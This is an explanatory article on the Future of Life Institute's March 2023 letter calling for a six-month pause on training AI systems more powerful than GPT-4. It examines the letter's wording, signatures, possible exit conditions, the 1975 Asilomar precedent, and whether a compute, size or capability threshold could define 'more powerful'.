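# The March 2023 call for a six-month pause on training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4

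## What did the March 2023 letter ask for?

The open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), dated 22 March 2023, asked all AI labs to stop training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was then OpenAI's newest model. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, nuclear weapons and biotechnology, published the letter. More than 30,000 people signed it, including Elon Musk and the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. A year later, FLI's executive director, Anthony Aguirre, wrote in *The Pause Letter* (2024) that no AI company had paused.

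The letter is about two pages long, and its request takes up three sentences. These set a minimum length of six months for the pause, limit it to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and include a fallback in case the labs do not agree.

### GPT-4 and the training of large models

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, eight days before the letter's date. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a model that takes in text and images and produces text. It scored in the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor, GPT-3.5, scored in the bottom 10%. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, it answered 86.4% correctly, compared with 70.0% for GPT-3.5. It also invented facts and made simple reasoning errors. Perrigo (2023), in *Elon Musk Signs Open Letter Urging AI Labs to Pump the Brakes*, called GPT-4 the most powerful AI system ever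 released, so "more powerful than GPT-4" roughly meant more powerful than anything the public had used.

A model of this kind consists of a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters. In a training run, which lasts weeks or months, computers set those numbers by processing data. During the long first stage, pretraining, the model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a stretch of text, and the computers adjust the parameters to make the right token slightly more likely. This repeats over an enormous body of text. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves. For GPT-4, OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge the model's answers and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely.

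OpenAI found that GPT-4's exam results came mostly from pretraining. On multiple-choice exam questions, the model did equally well on average before and after the human-feedback stage. The later safety work affected other behavior. For instance, GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to answer requests for disallowed content. According to the launch announcement, which the programmer Simon Willison (2023) copied onto his blog on release day, OpenAI spent six months aligning GPT-4, the same length of time as the pause FLI asked for.

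Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into a run, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). It matters because more of it makes models better in a fairly regular way. Shortly after GPT-4's run began, OpenAI predicted how the run would end by fitting a curve to much smaller models:

L(C) = aC^b + c

Here C is training compute and L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. The constants a, b and c come from the fit. Because b is negative, loss falls as compute grows, and c is the error that no amount of compute removes. The prediction was accurate even though the small models had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI acknowledged that particular skills were harder to forecast than overall loss. FLI was partly referring to this difficulty when it wrote of "unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities".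 OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size and training compute, citing competition and safety, which made the model difficult to use as a standard of comparison.

Few organisations could run training on this scale. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on Microsoft's supercomputers. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on 31 March, describes the affected developers as "a very small pool of actors", but neither it nor the letter lists them. Journalists decided for themselves who had to respond. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, noted that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not yet commented, and quoted a spokesperson for Anthropic, a startup founded by former OpenAI researchers.

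### The operative passage

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) based its request on a recent OpenAI statement about artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across most tasks). OpenAI had written that it might at some point be important to get independent review before training future systems, and for the most advanced efforts to agree to limit how fast the compute used for new models grew. FLI quoted this, replied "We agree. That point is now," and then called for the pause.

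The letter asked "all AI labs" to pause training "immediately". "Pause" most naturally means that labs should stop runs already under way as well as hold off on new ones. In practice, the GPT-4 threshold limited the request to the handful of developers who could train a more powerful system.

The halt was to last "at least 6 months", with no maximum. The three sentences don't give a restart date, set a test for ending the halt, or mention repeating it for later models, though an earlier line in the letter says powerful systems should be developed "only once we are confident that their effects will be positive". The Future of Life Institute counted the six months from the date on the letter. Its press release of 21 September, *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023), put the half-year mark on the following day. The shortest pause that would have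 met the request therefore ran from 22 March to 22 September 2023.

The letter asked AI labs to pause "the training of AI systems" more powerful than GPT-4. That phrase does not cover release, sale or use, so a lab that had already trained such a model could have released it during the pause without breaching the letter's wording.

The letter did not define "more powerful than GPT-4". Kahn pointed this out within a day of its release. Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of one of the papers the letter cites, made the same point in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. FLI's FAQ later suggested training compute as a measure.

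The second sentence adds that the pause should be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors". To comply, even a lab that was not training a large model would have had to announce a halt and give outsiders some way to confirm it. Kahn observed that the letter offers no method for confirming a halt. The closest it comes is a later request for governments to track large pools of computing power, but no such system existed in March 2023, so a pause starting "immediately" would have had to do without it.

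The letter asked for a pause that included "all key actors", so one lab stopping alone would not have met the request. The Future of Life Institute did not define which actors were key. In its FAQ, the institute explained the request by supposing that the labs would themselves like a pause but felt competitive pressure to continue, and that a public commitment by all of them would relieve that pressure.

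As a fallback, the letter asked governments to "step in and institute a moratorium" if the labs could not arrange a pause "quickly". It set no date for moving from a voluntary pause to a compulsory one, and it named no government or legal instrument. Because the labs were in more than one country, several governments would have had to act at once for a moratorium to cover all key actors.

### Work during the pause, and what could continue

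The letter asked the labs to work with independent experts during the pause to write and put into practice a set of shared safety protocols for designing and developing advanced AI. Outside experts would audit and oversee the protocols. Any system that followed them should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", a phrase adapted from criminal trials. In a footnote, the letter claims ample legal precedent and cites the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. But the line it quotes asks only that AI systems not pose an "unreasonable safety risk". That is a good deal weaker, because a product can carry a reasonable level of risk while leaving plenty of doubt about its safety.

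The letter called for research to shift towards making the strongest existing systems more accurate, more transparent and better aligned with what people intend, among other improvements. Much of that work is done through post-training, so the letter was almost certainly not a call to stop all training. But further training can also make a model more capable, and FLI did not specify when an improved GPT-4 would itself become "more powerful than GPT-4".

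In parallel, developers were to work with policymakers on governance. FLI set out seven measures as a minimum:

- new regulatory authorities dedicated to AI
- oversight and tracking of highly capable systems and of large pools of computing power
- provenance and watermarking systems, to tell real content from synthetic and to trace leaked models
- auditing and certification
- liability for harm that AI causes
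- public funding for technical safety research
- institutions able to cope with the economic and political disruption that AI will bring

The letter does not make these measures a condition for resuming training, and they could hardly have been completed in six months. The FAQ acknowledges that the governance work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". FLI later added some detail in a policy paper, *Policymaking in the Pause*, published on 12 April. By September, FLI's recommendations included compulsory registration of large accumulations of computing resources and licences for deploying powerful systems, which developers would get only by proving the systems safe. The licensing proposal goes further than the letter, which called for a halt only to training.

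The proposed pause had wide exemptions. FLI wrote that it did not mean "a pause on AI development in general", and explained in the FAQ that other research could continue and people could keep using systems already on the market. GPT-4 would have stayed on sale, and labs behind OpenAI could have trained models up to its level throughout the six months, which would have narrowed OpenAI's lead. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and FLI's president, also told Albergotti (2023), in *Author of 'pause AI' letter reflects on its impact*, that the call covered "ever more gigantic models" and not everything.

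### Drafting and signatures

According to the FAQ, FLI's staff wrote the letter in consultation with Bengio, Russell and other AI experts, and with the heads of several AI-focused NGOs. The other signatories learned of the letter only when FLI asked them to sign. Musk's role drew suspicion because he had co-founded OpenAI and then broken with it, and because the Musk Foundation is a major donor to FLI. Tegmark told Reuters that Musk did not help draft the letter and that it was not about one company.

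*Why They're Worried* (Struckman and Kupiec, 2023), an interview study by two MIT students, reports that FLI personally approached hundreds of researchers and industry figures weeks before publication. The letter is dated 22 March, but the public first saw it on 28 March, American time. Mila, Bengio's institute, dates his signature to 29 March in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*.

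FLI's list of prominent signatories mixes AI researchers with public figures such as the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. A few worked at AI companies. Emad Mostaque ran Stability AI, Connor Leahy ran Conjecture, and three others listed Google's DeepMind as their employer. Perrigo found no OpenAI employees among the first signatories. The list names only individuals, so the DeepMind employees' signatures did not commit the company to anything.

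The early list also included people who had not signed. FLI had placed the letter under embargo, but someone shared it on social media too soon, and pranksters added names. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Bill Gates both appeared near the top. Aguirre told Gorrell, in *"Ja Rule" "Signed" The AI Open Letter Today*, that both signatures were fake and that FLI had removed them and tightened its vetting. Altman's name reappeared after the embargo ended. Vice's *The Open Letter to Stop 'Dangerous' AI Race Is a Huge Mess* also reports fake signatures for the Chinese president Xi Jinping and Meta's chief AI scientist Yann LeCun. Altman's was the damaging one because it suggested that the head of the leading lab had called on his own company to stop. In response, FLI kept collecting signatures but held new names off the public list until it had checked them. It said it had verified the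 names near the top directly.

That backlog probably explains why the published totals differ so much. Perrigo counted more than 1,000 names on 29 March, and Reuters more than 1,800 on 31 March. The same day, Akhil (2023), in the *Future of Life Institute Newsletter*, claimed over 30,000, and FLI's FAQ claimed over 1,800 chief executives alone. A copy of the letter from 5 May shows 27,565, while Struckman and Kupiec, writing at about that time, give more than 50,000. The count on FLI's web page for the letter later reached 31,810. Some figures probably count names received and others only names that passed the check. If so, the figure to use is the one FLI settled on, "more than 30,000".

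### The standing of the FAQ

The FAQ is the fullest account of what the drafters meant, and anyone trying to apply the letter as a rule has to rely on it. But it opens with a disclaimer that FLI prepared it and that it does not necessarily reflect the signatories' views. FLI also describes it as a live document, open to revision. The hundreds of experts whom FLI approached before publishing the letter signed before the FAQ existed. Some of them did not even agree with the letter's text. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told Struckman and Kupiec that he "disagreed with almost every line" and had signed for other reasons.

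The FAQ also words the request differently, as a pause on training models "larger than GPT-4 for 6 months". It replaces "more powerful" with "larger", though a smaller model with better training can outperform a larger one, and it drops "at least", which turns a minimum into a fixed term. FLI does not seem to have intended a correction, since Aguirre went back to "at least six months" and "more powerful than GPT-4" when he restated the request in March 2024.

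## Did the letter ask for a minimum interval between models?

No, the Future of Life Institute asked for one pause, counted from the date on its letter, not a new wait after each later model. A standing rule would have affected the same lab quite differently, though the request is easy to mistake for one because it specified at least six months and came just after a major release.

### The two rules written out

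Let T be 22 March 2023, the date on the letter. A one-off pause forbids training above the threshold at any time t for which

T ≤ t < T + 6 months

An interval mandate has no fixed T. Number a developer's main models in order, and let e(n) be the date on which training run n ends and s(n+1) the date on which the next run starts. Then

s(n+1) − e(n) ≥ D, for every n

where D is the required wait. The words "for every n" make this a standing rule. After ten models a developer would have waited at least nine times D, whereas the pause costs it six months once.

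A lab can keep either rule while breaking the other. Suppose a lab finished a model in August 2022 and began training a more powerful one on 1 March 2023. It has kept a six-month minimum interval, but it breaks the pause if it continues training after 22 March. If the lab instead waits until 22 September, trains a model above the threshold for three months, and starts another the day after finishing, it has kept the pause but broken the interval mandate.

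The proposed pause would have applied to every lab from the same day, including newcomers. An interval mandate counts from a developer's own previous model, so a company training its first large model would not have to wait unless the rule also counted from other companies' models.

### What the wording supports

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote of "this pause" in the singular, wanted it to begin "immediately", and tied it to one model, GPT-4. In its FAQ, FLI replied to the worry that other countries would catch up by saying that six months is not long enough for that. This reply relies on the halt being short. It would not work for a required interval between models above the GPT-4 threshold, since the leaders would have to stop after every model while developers below the threshold carried on.

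In the letter, "at least" sets the minimum length of a single pause, although the phrase does suggest a standing rule, since a rule requiring a minimum interval between models would probably use it too. If the labs had stopped for a year, that would still have been one pause.

The letter's general principle goes further and applies to every future model. The Future of Life Institute wrote that the confidence required before development must "increase with the magnitude of a system's potential effects". If confidence comes from testing, and testing takes time, then labs would have to wait longer before developing stronger models, and D would grow with each generation. But the principle concerns evidence, so a lab that could justify its confidence in a week would only have to wait a week.

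The closest FLI came to a rule about time between models was the eventual limit on the growth of training compute that it quoted from OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay of February 2023. Let C(n) be the training compute of model n, t(n) its date in years, and g the largest growth factor allowed per year. The limit is then

C(n+1) ≤ C(n) × g^(t(n+1) − t(n))

which, for g above 1, rearranges to

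t(n+1) − t(n) ≥ log(C(n+1)/C(n)) / log g

A limit on compute growth therefore implies a minimum interval between models, which depends on how much more compute the new model uses. OpenAI gave no figure for the limit. If labs had agreed to at most double compute each year, a model with ten times its predecessor's compute would have had to come at least 3.3 years later, and one with 1.5 times the compute about seven months later. A lab that increased compute only slightly each time could have trained a new model every month.

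FLI endorsed a limit on growth but asked instead for a six-month pause, which would have held the labs at GPT-4's level and set no limit afterwards. On 22 September, a lab could have started a training run a hundred times larger than GPT-4's without violating the request.

OpenAI's essay was vague about timing throughout. It also favoured independent audits before releases, public standards for when to stop a training run, and coordination among developers to slow down "at critical junctures", but it did not define those junctures. *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares OpenAI to an oil company that carries on as normal while planning to deal with climate change at some indefinite point. FLI did give a date when it wrote "That point is now", but for a different measure.

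### Three dates from which to count

The starting point makes a large difference to a six-month rule. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the safety document that accompanied the release, GPT-4 finished training in August 2022. That gives three candidates:

| Clock starts at | Date | Six months later | Position on 22 March 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of GPT-4's training | August 2022 | February 2023 | Already over |
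| GPT-4's release | 14 March 2023 | 14 September 2023 | Eight days gone |
| Date on the letter | 22 March 2023 | 22 September 2023 | Starting |

A six-month interval counted from the end of GPT-4's training would have expired before the letter appeared, so OpenAI could have begun training a successor in late February or early March 2023. Delaying the successor until 22 September would have required an interval of about thirteen months. A six-month interval counted from GPT-4's release would have ended on almost the same date as the letter's pause, which is probably why the pause looks like an interval between models. The two dates are close only because the letter happened to appear soon after the release.

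"Finished training" is also ambiguous. OpenAI went on improving the model after August and ran its own adversarial tests on the launch version on 10 March 2023, so August was probably the end of pretraining only. A commenter in the forum thread *Were OpenAI also, in theory, able to release sooner than they did* reads the date the same way. The commenter, guessing from outside OpenAI, takes the behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in February 2023 as a sign that post-training had not produced a releasable model in 2022. If post-training counts, a six-month interval could start as late as March 2023 and last until September. An interval mandate would have to specify which stage it counts from, and even then a lab that kept adjusting a model after launch could dispute the date.

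It also would have been impossible for anyone outside OpenAI to check whether the company was keeping such an interval, because it disclosed the August date only when it released GPT-4 in March, after the six months were over. Outsiders can check a rule based on training dates only if labs report when runs start and end, whereas release dates are public.

### Training or release

If a rule restricts training, the more powerful model doesn't exist during the wait, so nobody can steal it, and its developer can't use it internally or learn from testing it. If a rule restricts only release, all of this can happen, and the developer can also start on the next model. It could train several generations back to back in private and release them six months apart.

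Before FLI proposed a six-month pause, OpenAI had considered delaying GPT-4's release by a further six months. It was worried about "acceleration risk", meaning a race that lowers safety standards, spreads bad norms and brings powerful AI sooner. It recruited forecasters with strong track records, who predicted that the delay would reduce this risk, as would a quieter launch. OpenAI described its forecasting methods as experimental. It also judged that GPT-4's international effect would come mostly through demand for competing products in other countries. That would explain why a delay might help, since rivals respond to what they can see.

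Counted from GPT-4's actual launch, that delay would have ended in September 2023, at about the same time as FLI's pause. But the forecasters' option would have kept GPT-4 from the public while letting OpenAI train its successor, whereas FLI's pause would have stopped work on the successor and left GPT-4 on sale.

A halt to training also doesn't affect releases right away. Sam Altman told an audience at MIT in April that OpenAI had waited six months after training GPT-4 before releasing it, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says startup currently not training GPT-5 AI model* (2023). The dates in the System Card put the wait at six and a half months or more. A model that finished training the day before the pause began, and then took as long to reach the public, would have come out in October 2023 or later, so the whole pause could have passed without any visible change in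 what labs released.

The pause was harsher than an interval mandate for runs already under way. An interval mandate governs only when a run may start, whereas the pause would have interrupted runs in progress. Under the interval mandate, a four-month run begun on 1 March 2023 would finish on 1 July. Under the pause, it would stop after three weeks, resume on 22 September and finish on 1 January 2024. Stopping a run partway is technically possible. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its newest models for two weeks in July 2026 after a security problem.

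### When the pause would have ended

Two exit conditions fit what FLI wrote. If only the date matters, labs may resume at T + 6 months. If the safety protocols matter too, and S is the date on which they are in force, labs may resume at

max(T + 6 months, S)

The letter's wording gives some support to the reading that the pause would end after six months, with or without safety protocols. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) told labs to "use this pause" to write and adopt the protocols, which describes how to spend the time, and it did not forbid them to resume without protocols. But on that reading, a lab could have complied by waiting six months and doing no safety work. "At least" suggests that FLI meant the pause to continue past six months if the protocols weren't ready, as does the principle that confidence must come before development. FLI also ended the letter by hoping for "a long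 AI summer" in which society adapts to the systems it already has, which would be hard to do in six months.

The safety protocols were unlikely to be finished within six months. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) conceded that the governance measures would take longer than that, and the protocols depended on one of those measures, the auditing and certification system. So either labs would have resumed training in September with the protocols unfinished, or the six months would have been only the start of a pause of unknown length. FLI did not name anyone to decide when the protocols were good enough.

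Later proposals separate the two ideas more clearly. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) distinguishes a short-term pause from a long-term moratorium, and suggests that much of the moratorium could be planned during the pause, when more people would be working on the problem. It leaves open when a secure, monitored project could safely be exempted. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a standing ability to block training runs based on agreed safety thresholds rather than a set number of months.

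### The recombinant-DNA moratorium of 1974–75

When asked for precedents, the Future of Life Institute pointed to the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, which is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms. The letter itself cites other halts, including those on human cloning and gain-of-function research, without giving their lengths. The Asilomar pause is a useful comparison because it was also a single pause, and its organisers wrote its terms differently.

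The halt on some recombinant DNA experiments began with *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues, 1974), a letter published in *Science* on 26 July 1974. It asked scientists everywhere to join its signatories in deferring two types of experiment. The first might give bacteria antibiotic resistance or toxins that they did not already have. The second linked DNA from cancer-causing or other animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria. A biologist could tell from these descriptions whether a planned experiment fell under the halt. The 1974 letter asked colleagues "not to initiate" such work, so its request was mainly about new experiments.

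They set no length for the deferral, which was to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or had adequate methods for preventing the spread of the molecules. In the notation above, they used S without the six months. But they also asked for an international meeting early the next year, which gave the work a deadline. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes how the organisers met in September 1974 and set up three working groups to bring draft reports to the meeting. The group on animal viruses misunderstood the schedule and wrote its draft the night before the conference opened.

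The conference ended on 27 February 1975, seven months after the letter. Fredrickson puts the halt at six months, while *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) puts it at eight. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) allowed most work to go ahead under one of four levels of containment, matched to the estimated risk. Some experiments stayed off limits, including the cloning of DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. The precautions were to be strictest at first and to change with new knowledge. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued formal guidelines in July 1976, almost two years after the halt began. A standing rule about safety therefore replaced the moratorium. It was quite close to FLI's principle that confidence should grow with a system's potential effects, and it set no minimum interval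 between experiments.

The precedent helps FLI least on compliance. Nobody enforced the moratorium, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that scientists observed it universally, although many protested. Grace (2015), in *The Asilomar Conference*, a study of the episode as a model for AI safety, reports that the organisers kept the list of deferred experiments short partly so that others would accept it. She also cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who suspects that agreement was easier in a small field with less competition and commercial pressure. The people asking for the halt included leading practitioners who were giving up their own experiments, whereas few of FLI's signatories could stop a training run.

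There was still rivalry. *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* (Cassata and de Chadarevian, 2025) quotes a Swiss laboratory director who had heard the complaint that the Americans had got their first results, would probably continue exploring them, and were using the moratorium to keep others out. FLI's pause invited a similar suspicion, since it would have begun just after OpenAI had released the leading model. Commercial interest was growing too. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) notes that Stanford University applied for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, during the halt, and that researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, later broke the post-Asilomar rules in the race to clone the insulin gene. Companies did not have to follow the NIH guidelines, but Grace found that they followed them more rigorously than most academic laboratories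 did, because they had more money to spend on safety and strong incentives to comply.

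## What would have counted as "more powerful than GPT-4"?

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) described its threshold in three ways. It wrote "more powerful than GPT-4" in the letter and "larger than GPT-4" in one answer of the FAQ, and in another answer it suggested a line based on training compute. Each gives a different test:

- Capability: the pause covers a model that can do more than GPT-4.
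- Size: the pause covers a model with more parameters than GPT-4.
- Compute: the pause covers a training run that takes more FLOP than GPT-4's run did.

In March 2023 the three tests would probably have given the same result for most planned runs, because labs were improving their models largely by making them bigger and training them on more data. The tests give different results for models improved in other ways, which have become common since.

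The Future of Life Institute's own FAQ included the objection that nobody knows what "more powerful than GPT-4" means. The institute replied that most researchers "currently" considered the total computation in a training run a good proxy for a model's power, so a pause could apply to runs above some threshold, but it gave no number. Compute has a large practical advantage for a rule about training because a lab can calculate it in advance from the number of chips and days it plans to use, whereas nobody can measure what a model can do until it has been at least partly trained.

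### What outsiders knew about GPT-4

OpenAI published neither GPT-4's size nor its training compute, so only OpenAI could have applied either line exactly. Google or Anthropic would have had to guess whether its next training run was bigger than GPT-4's. FLI could have avoided this by setting the line at a specific number of FLOP, as lawmakers later did.

The usual estimate comes from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models. It puts GPT-4's training at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to the database, explains two main ways of getting such a figure. If a developer publishes the model's design and the amount of data, Epoch AI counts the operations. If not, it works from the hardware:

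compute = number of chips × training time × peak speed of a chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed reached in practice, typically 30% to 50% in a large run. Epoch AI had to use the hardware method for GPT-4, relying on second-hand reports of the chips used and how long training took.

Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, puts GPT-4's training time at 90 to 100 days. Spread over 95 days, the estimated 2.1 × 10^25 operations come to about 2.6 × 10^18 per second. An Nvidia A100, the standard chip for large runs in 2022, peaks at 3.12 × 10^14 per second. OpenAI would have needed between 16,000 and 27,000 of them, depending on how much of that peak speed they reached.

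Epoch AI grades the GPT-4 figure "speculative", its lowest grade, which allows for an error of up to 31 times in either direction. Taken literally, that puts GPT-4 between 7 × 10^23 and 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP, and nobody could enforce a threshold that vague. The true value is probably much closer to the middle. The startup Inflection AI reported that its Inflection-2.5 model used 40% of GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI assumes this model took at least 10^25 FLOP, which would put GPT-4 at 2.5 × 10^25 or more. But Inflection was also outside OpenAI and may have relied on the same reports.

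For many later models, Epoch AI had no hardware details and inferred the training compute from test scores. For each test, it fits an S-shaped curve to models whose compute it knows and finds the compute that would normally produce the new model's score. It then takes the median across tests. On models with known compute, these estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method can greatly overestimate the compute of efficient models. It gave 4.6 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model that took 1.0 × 10^24. Because these estimates come from test scores, anyone who used them to apply the compute reading would in effect be applying the capability reading, with an extra source of error.

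### Why size is a poor measure

FLI's phrase "larger than GPT-4" is ambiguous because a model can have more than one size. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reported in July 2023 that GPT-4 had more than a trillion parameters and was sparse, meaning that it used only some of them at a time. The common sparse design, called a mixture of experts, divides much of the model into sub-networks and sends each token through a few of them. FLI did not specify whether "larger" referred to the total number of parameters or the much smaller number used for each token.

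The other problem is that size leaves out the data. A good approximation for the compute of a language model's training run is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of active parameters and D the number of tokens the model trains on. The 6 comes from the two operations, a multiplication and an addition, that each parameter contributes when the model processes a token, plus twice as many again to work out how to adjust it. So a lab can double the compute by doubling either the model or the data.

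Meta's Llama 3.1-405B would have been allowed under a pause on "larger" models but not under one based on training compute. It has 405 billion parameters, less than half of what SemiAnalysis reported for GPT-4. But Meta trained it on so much data that the run took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 1.8 times Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4.

### DeepSeek-V3

The compute reading fails in a different way, by letting through models that are better than GPT-4. DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. The model has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. That gives

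6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

or about a sixth of the estimate for GPT-4. Yet DeepSeek-V3 beat the original GPT-4 on many tests. On MMLU, DeepSeek reported 88.5%, compared with GPT-4's 86.4%. Labs don't all run MMLU in the same way, so that difference alone would not mean much, but the lead in mathematics was far larger. A compute line at GPT-4's level would have let DeepSeek train a more capable model with plenty of room to spare.

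The GPT-4 estimate is the weak part of this comparison, because Epoch AI's wide error range for it includes DeepSeek-V3's 3.3 × 10^24. But for GPT-4 to have used no more compute than DeepSeek-V3, OpenAI would have had to train it on only about 2,600 to 4,300 A100s for three months, which seems very few for the leading lab's largest run. The formula also leaves out post-training and the experiments DeepSeek ran beforehand, though post-training would have had to take more than five times as much compute as pretraining to close the gap.

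The result also depends on how one counts. Using all 671 billion parameters instead of the active 37 billion gives 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP, almost three times GPT-4, which would put the model under the pause. Epoch AI counts only the active experts, which is correct, because the others aren't used to process a given token. A smaller difference is that some developers count a multiplication followed by an addition as one operation, while Epoch AI counts two. Chips can also do arithmetic faster by using fewer digits, and Epoch AI counts these low-precision operations the same as high-precision ones. A legally binding compute threshold would have to define which operations count and how.

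DeepSeek-V3 appeared 15 months after the six-month pause would have ended. It is therefore a better objection to a compute threshold that stays in place for years than to one that lasts six months, since the longer a threshold stays in place, the more likely it is to go out of date.

### How fast a compute line goes out of date

Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put many models on one scale of capability, although the models had not all taken the same tests. They assume that the score of model m on benchmark b follows

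score(m, b) = σ(α_b × (A_m − D_b))

where A_m is the model's capability, D_b the benchmark's difficulty, α_b how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones, and σ an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1. Fitting all the scores together gives one capability number per model. Ho and colleagues could then look at how much compute models of equal capability had needed at different times. They estimated that the requirement falls about sixfold a year.

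At that rate, if a level of capability takes C₀ FLOP today, then t years later it takes

C(t) = C₀ / 6^t

Over six months the saving is a factor of about 2.4. A lab that kept up with this rate could have used just under GPT-4's compute in a run started on the last day of the pause, and trained a model that would have needed about 2.4 times as much on the first day. The threshold was already out of date when FLI set it, because OpenAI had finished GPT-4's main training run in August 2022. Seven months of progress at the same rate would have reduced the compute needed to match GPT-4 to about 7 × 10^24 FLOP by the date of the letter. By 22 September 2023, when the pause would have ended, it would have been about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, close to what DeepSeek used a year later.

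These figures are rough, and they assume that every lab knows the best methods. DeepSeek-V3 on its own would suggest slower progress, since a sixfold saving over the 28 months from August 2022 works out at a little over twofold a year. That is a minimum, because DeepSeek-V3 outperformed GPT-4. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) points out that many improvements help less in small runs. In Davidson's made-up example, a method saves about 10% at 10^20 FLOP but makes training four times as efficient at 10^25. It would therefore be a mistake to apply the sixfold rate year after year and conclude that anyone with a few chips can soon train a GPT-4.

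The best recent evidence on this comes from Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who published figures in December 2026 on how the company trains its Claude models. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that set performance records. That is less than five times the estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI trained four years earlier and which is far less capable.

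Most outsiders had guessed higher. In the forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), one commenter says they had estimated about 3 × 10^26 FLOP for Anthropic's Opus 4 models, but now thinks that was too high. The commenter adds that Kaplan's figure covers "most" models, so the largest may have used more. According to a clarification reported in the thread, the figure includes post-training. If so, Anthropic did not simply move compute from pretraining to a later stage that the figure left out.

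Training compute can even fall from one flagship model to the next. Epoch AI estimates that the final training run of OpenAI's GPT-5 took less compute than that of its predecessor, GPT-4.5, because OpenAI put more effort into post-training. If FLI had published its letter just after GPT-4.5 and asked for a pause on runs that used more compute than that model's, OpenAI could have trained GPT-5 without breaking the pause. Epoch AI thinks that developing GPT-5, including all the experiments, probably took more compute than developing GPT-4.5. A pause that counted experiments would therefore probably have covered GPT-5, but labs would have had to decide which experiments belonged to which model.

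Training runs of GPT-4's size have become ordinary. Lee calculates that by December 2025 Microsoft's data center in Atlanta could have done 23 of them a month. If the threshold were GPT-4's compute, a pause today would cover many runs that nobody considers at the frontier and might miss some that are.

### The trouble with measuring capability

FLI was worried about capability, and "more powerful" most naturally means more capable. But to obey a limit on capability, a lab has to know before training how capable the model will be. OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's overall loss from much smaller models, but not all of its specific skills. A lab could in good faith forecast a model slightly weaker than GPT-4 and end up with a stronger one, and FLI did not explain whether that would have broken the pause.

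A lab could get around this in two ways. It could start only those training runs that it expects to finish well below GPT-4, or it could test the unfinished model periodically and stop training when the model matches GPT-4. The second method needs no forecast, but it lets a lab train a model to GPT-4's level, and later post-training can then make that model more powerful than GPT-4.

A lab would also need to know which tests to use, and FLI did not name any. A new model might write better code than GPT-4 but do worse on the bar exam, and it isn't obvious whether that would make it more powerful. On Ho and colleagues' single scale, a model would be more powerful if its A_m were higher than GPT-4's. But the scale came out more than two years after the letter, and it still depends on which benchmarks go into it.

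Post-training raises a different difficulty, because it can make a model more capable with little or no change in pretraining. Radar Digital reports nearly identical pretraining loss for Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet. Their scores on Anthropic's internal capability index were 130, 133 and 140, so all or nearly all of the gain must have come from post-training. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better in pretraining than its o3, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, but GPT-4.5 scored 137 on the index and o3 scored 149. The index scores come from tests with differing settings, so small gaps may not mean much, though the 12-point gap between the OpenAI models is nearly twice the largest step between the Sonnet models.

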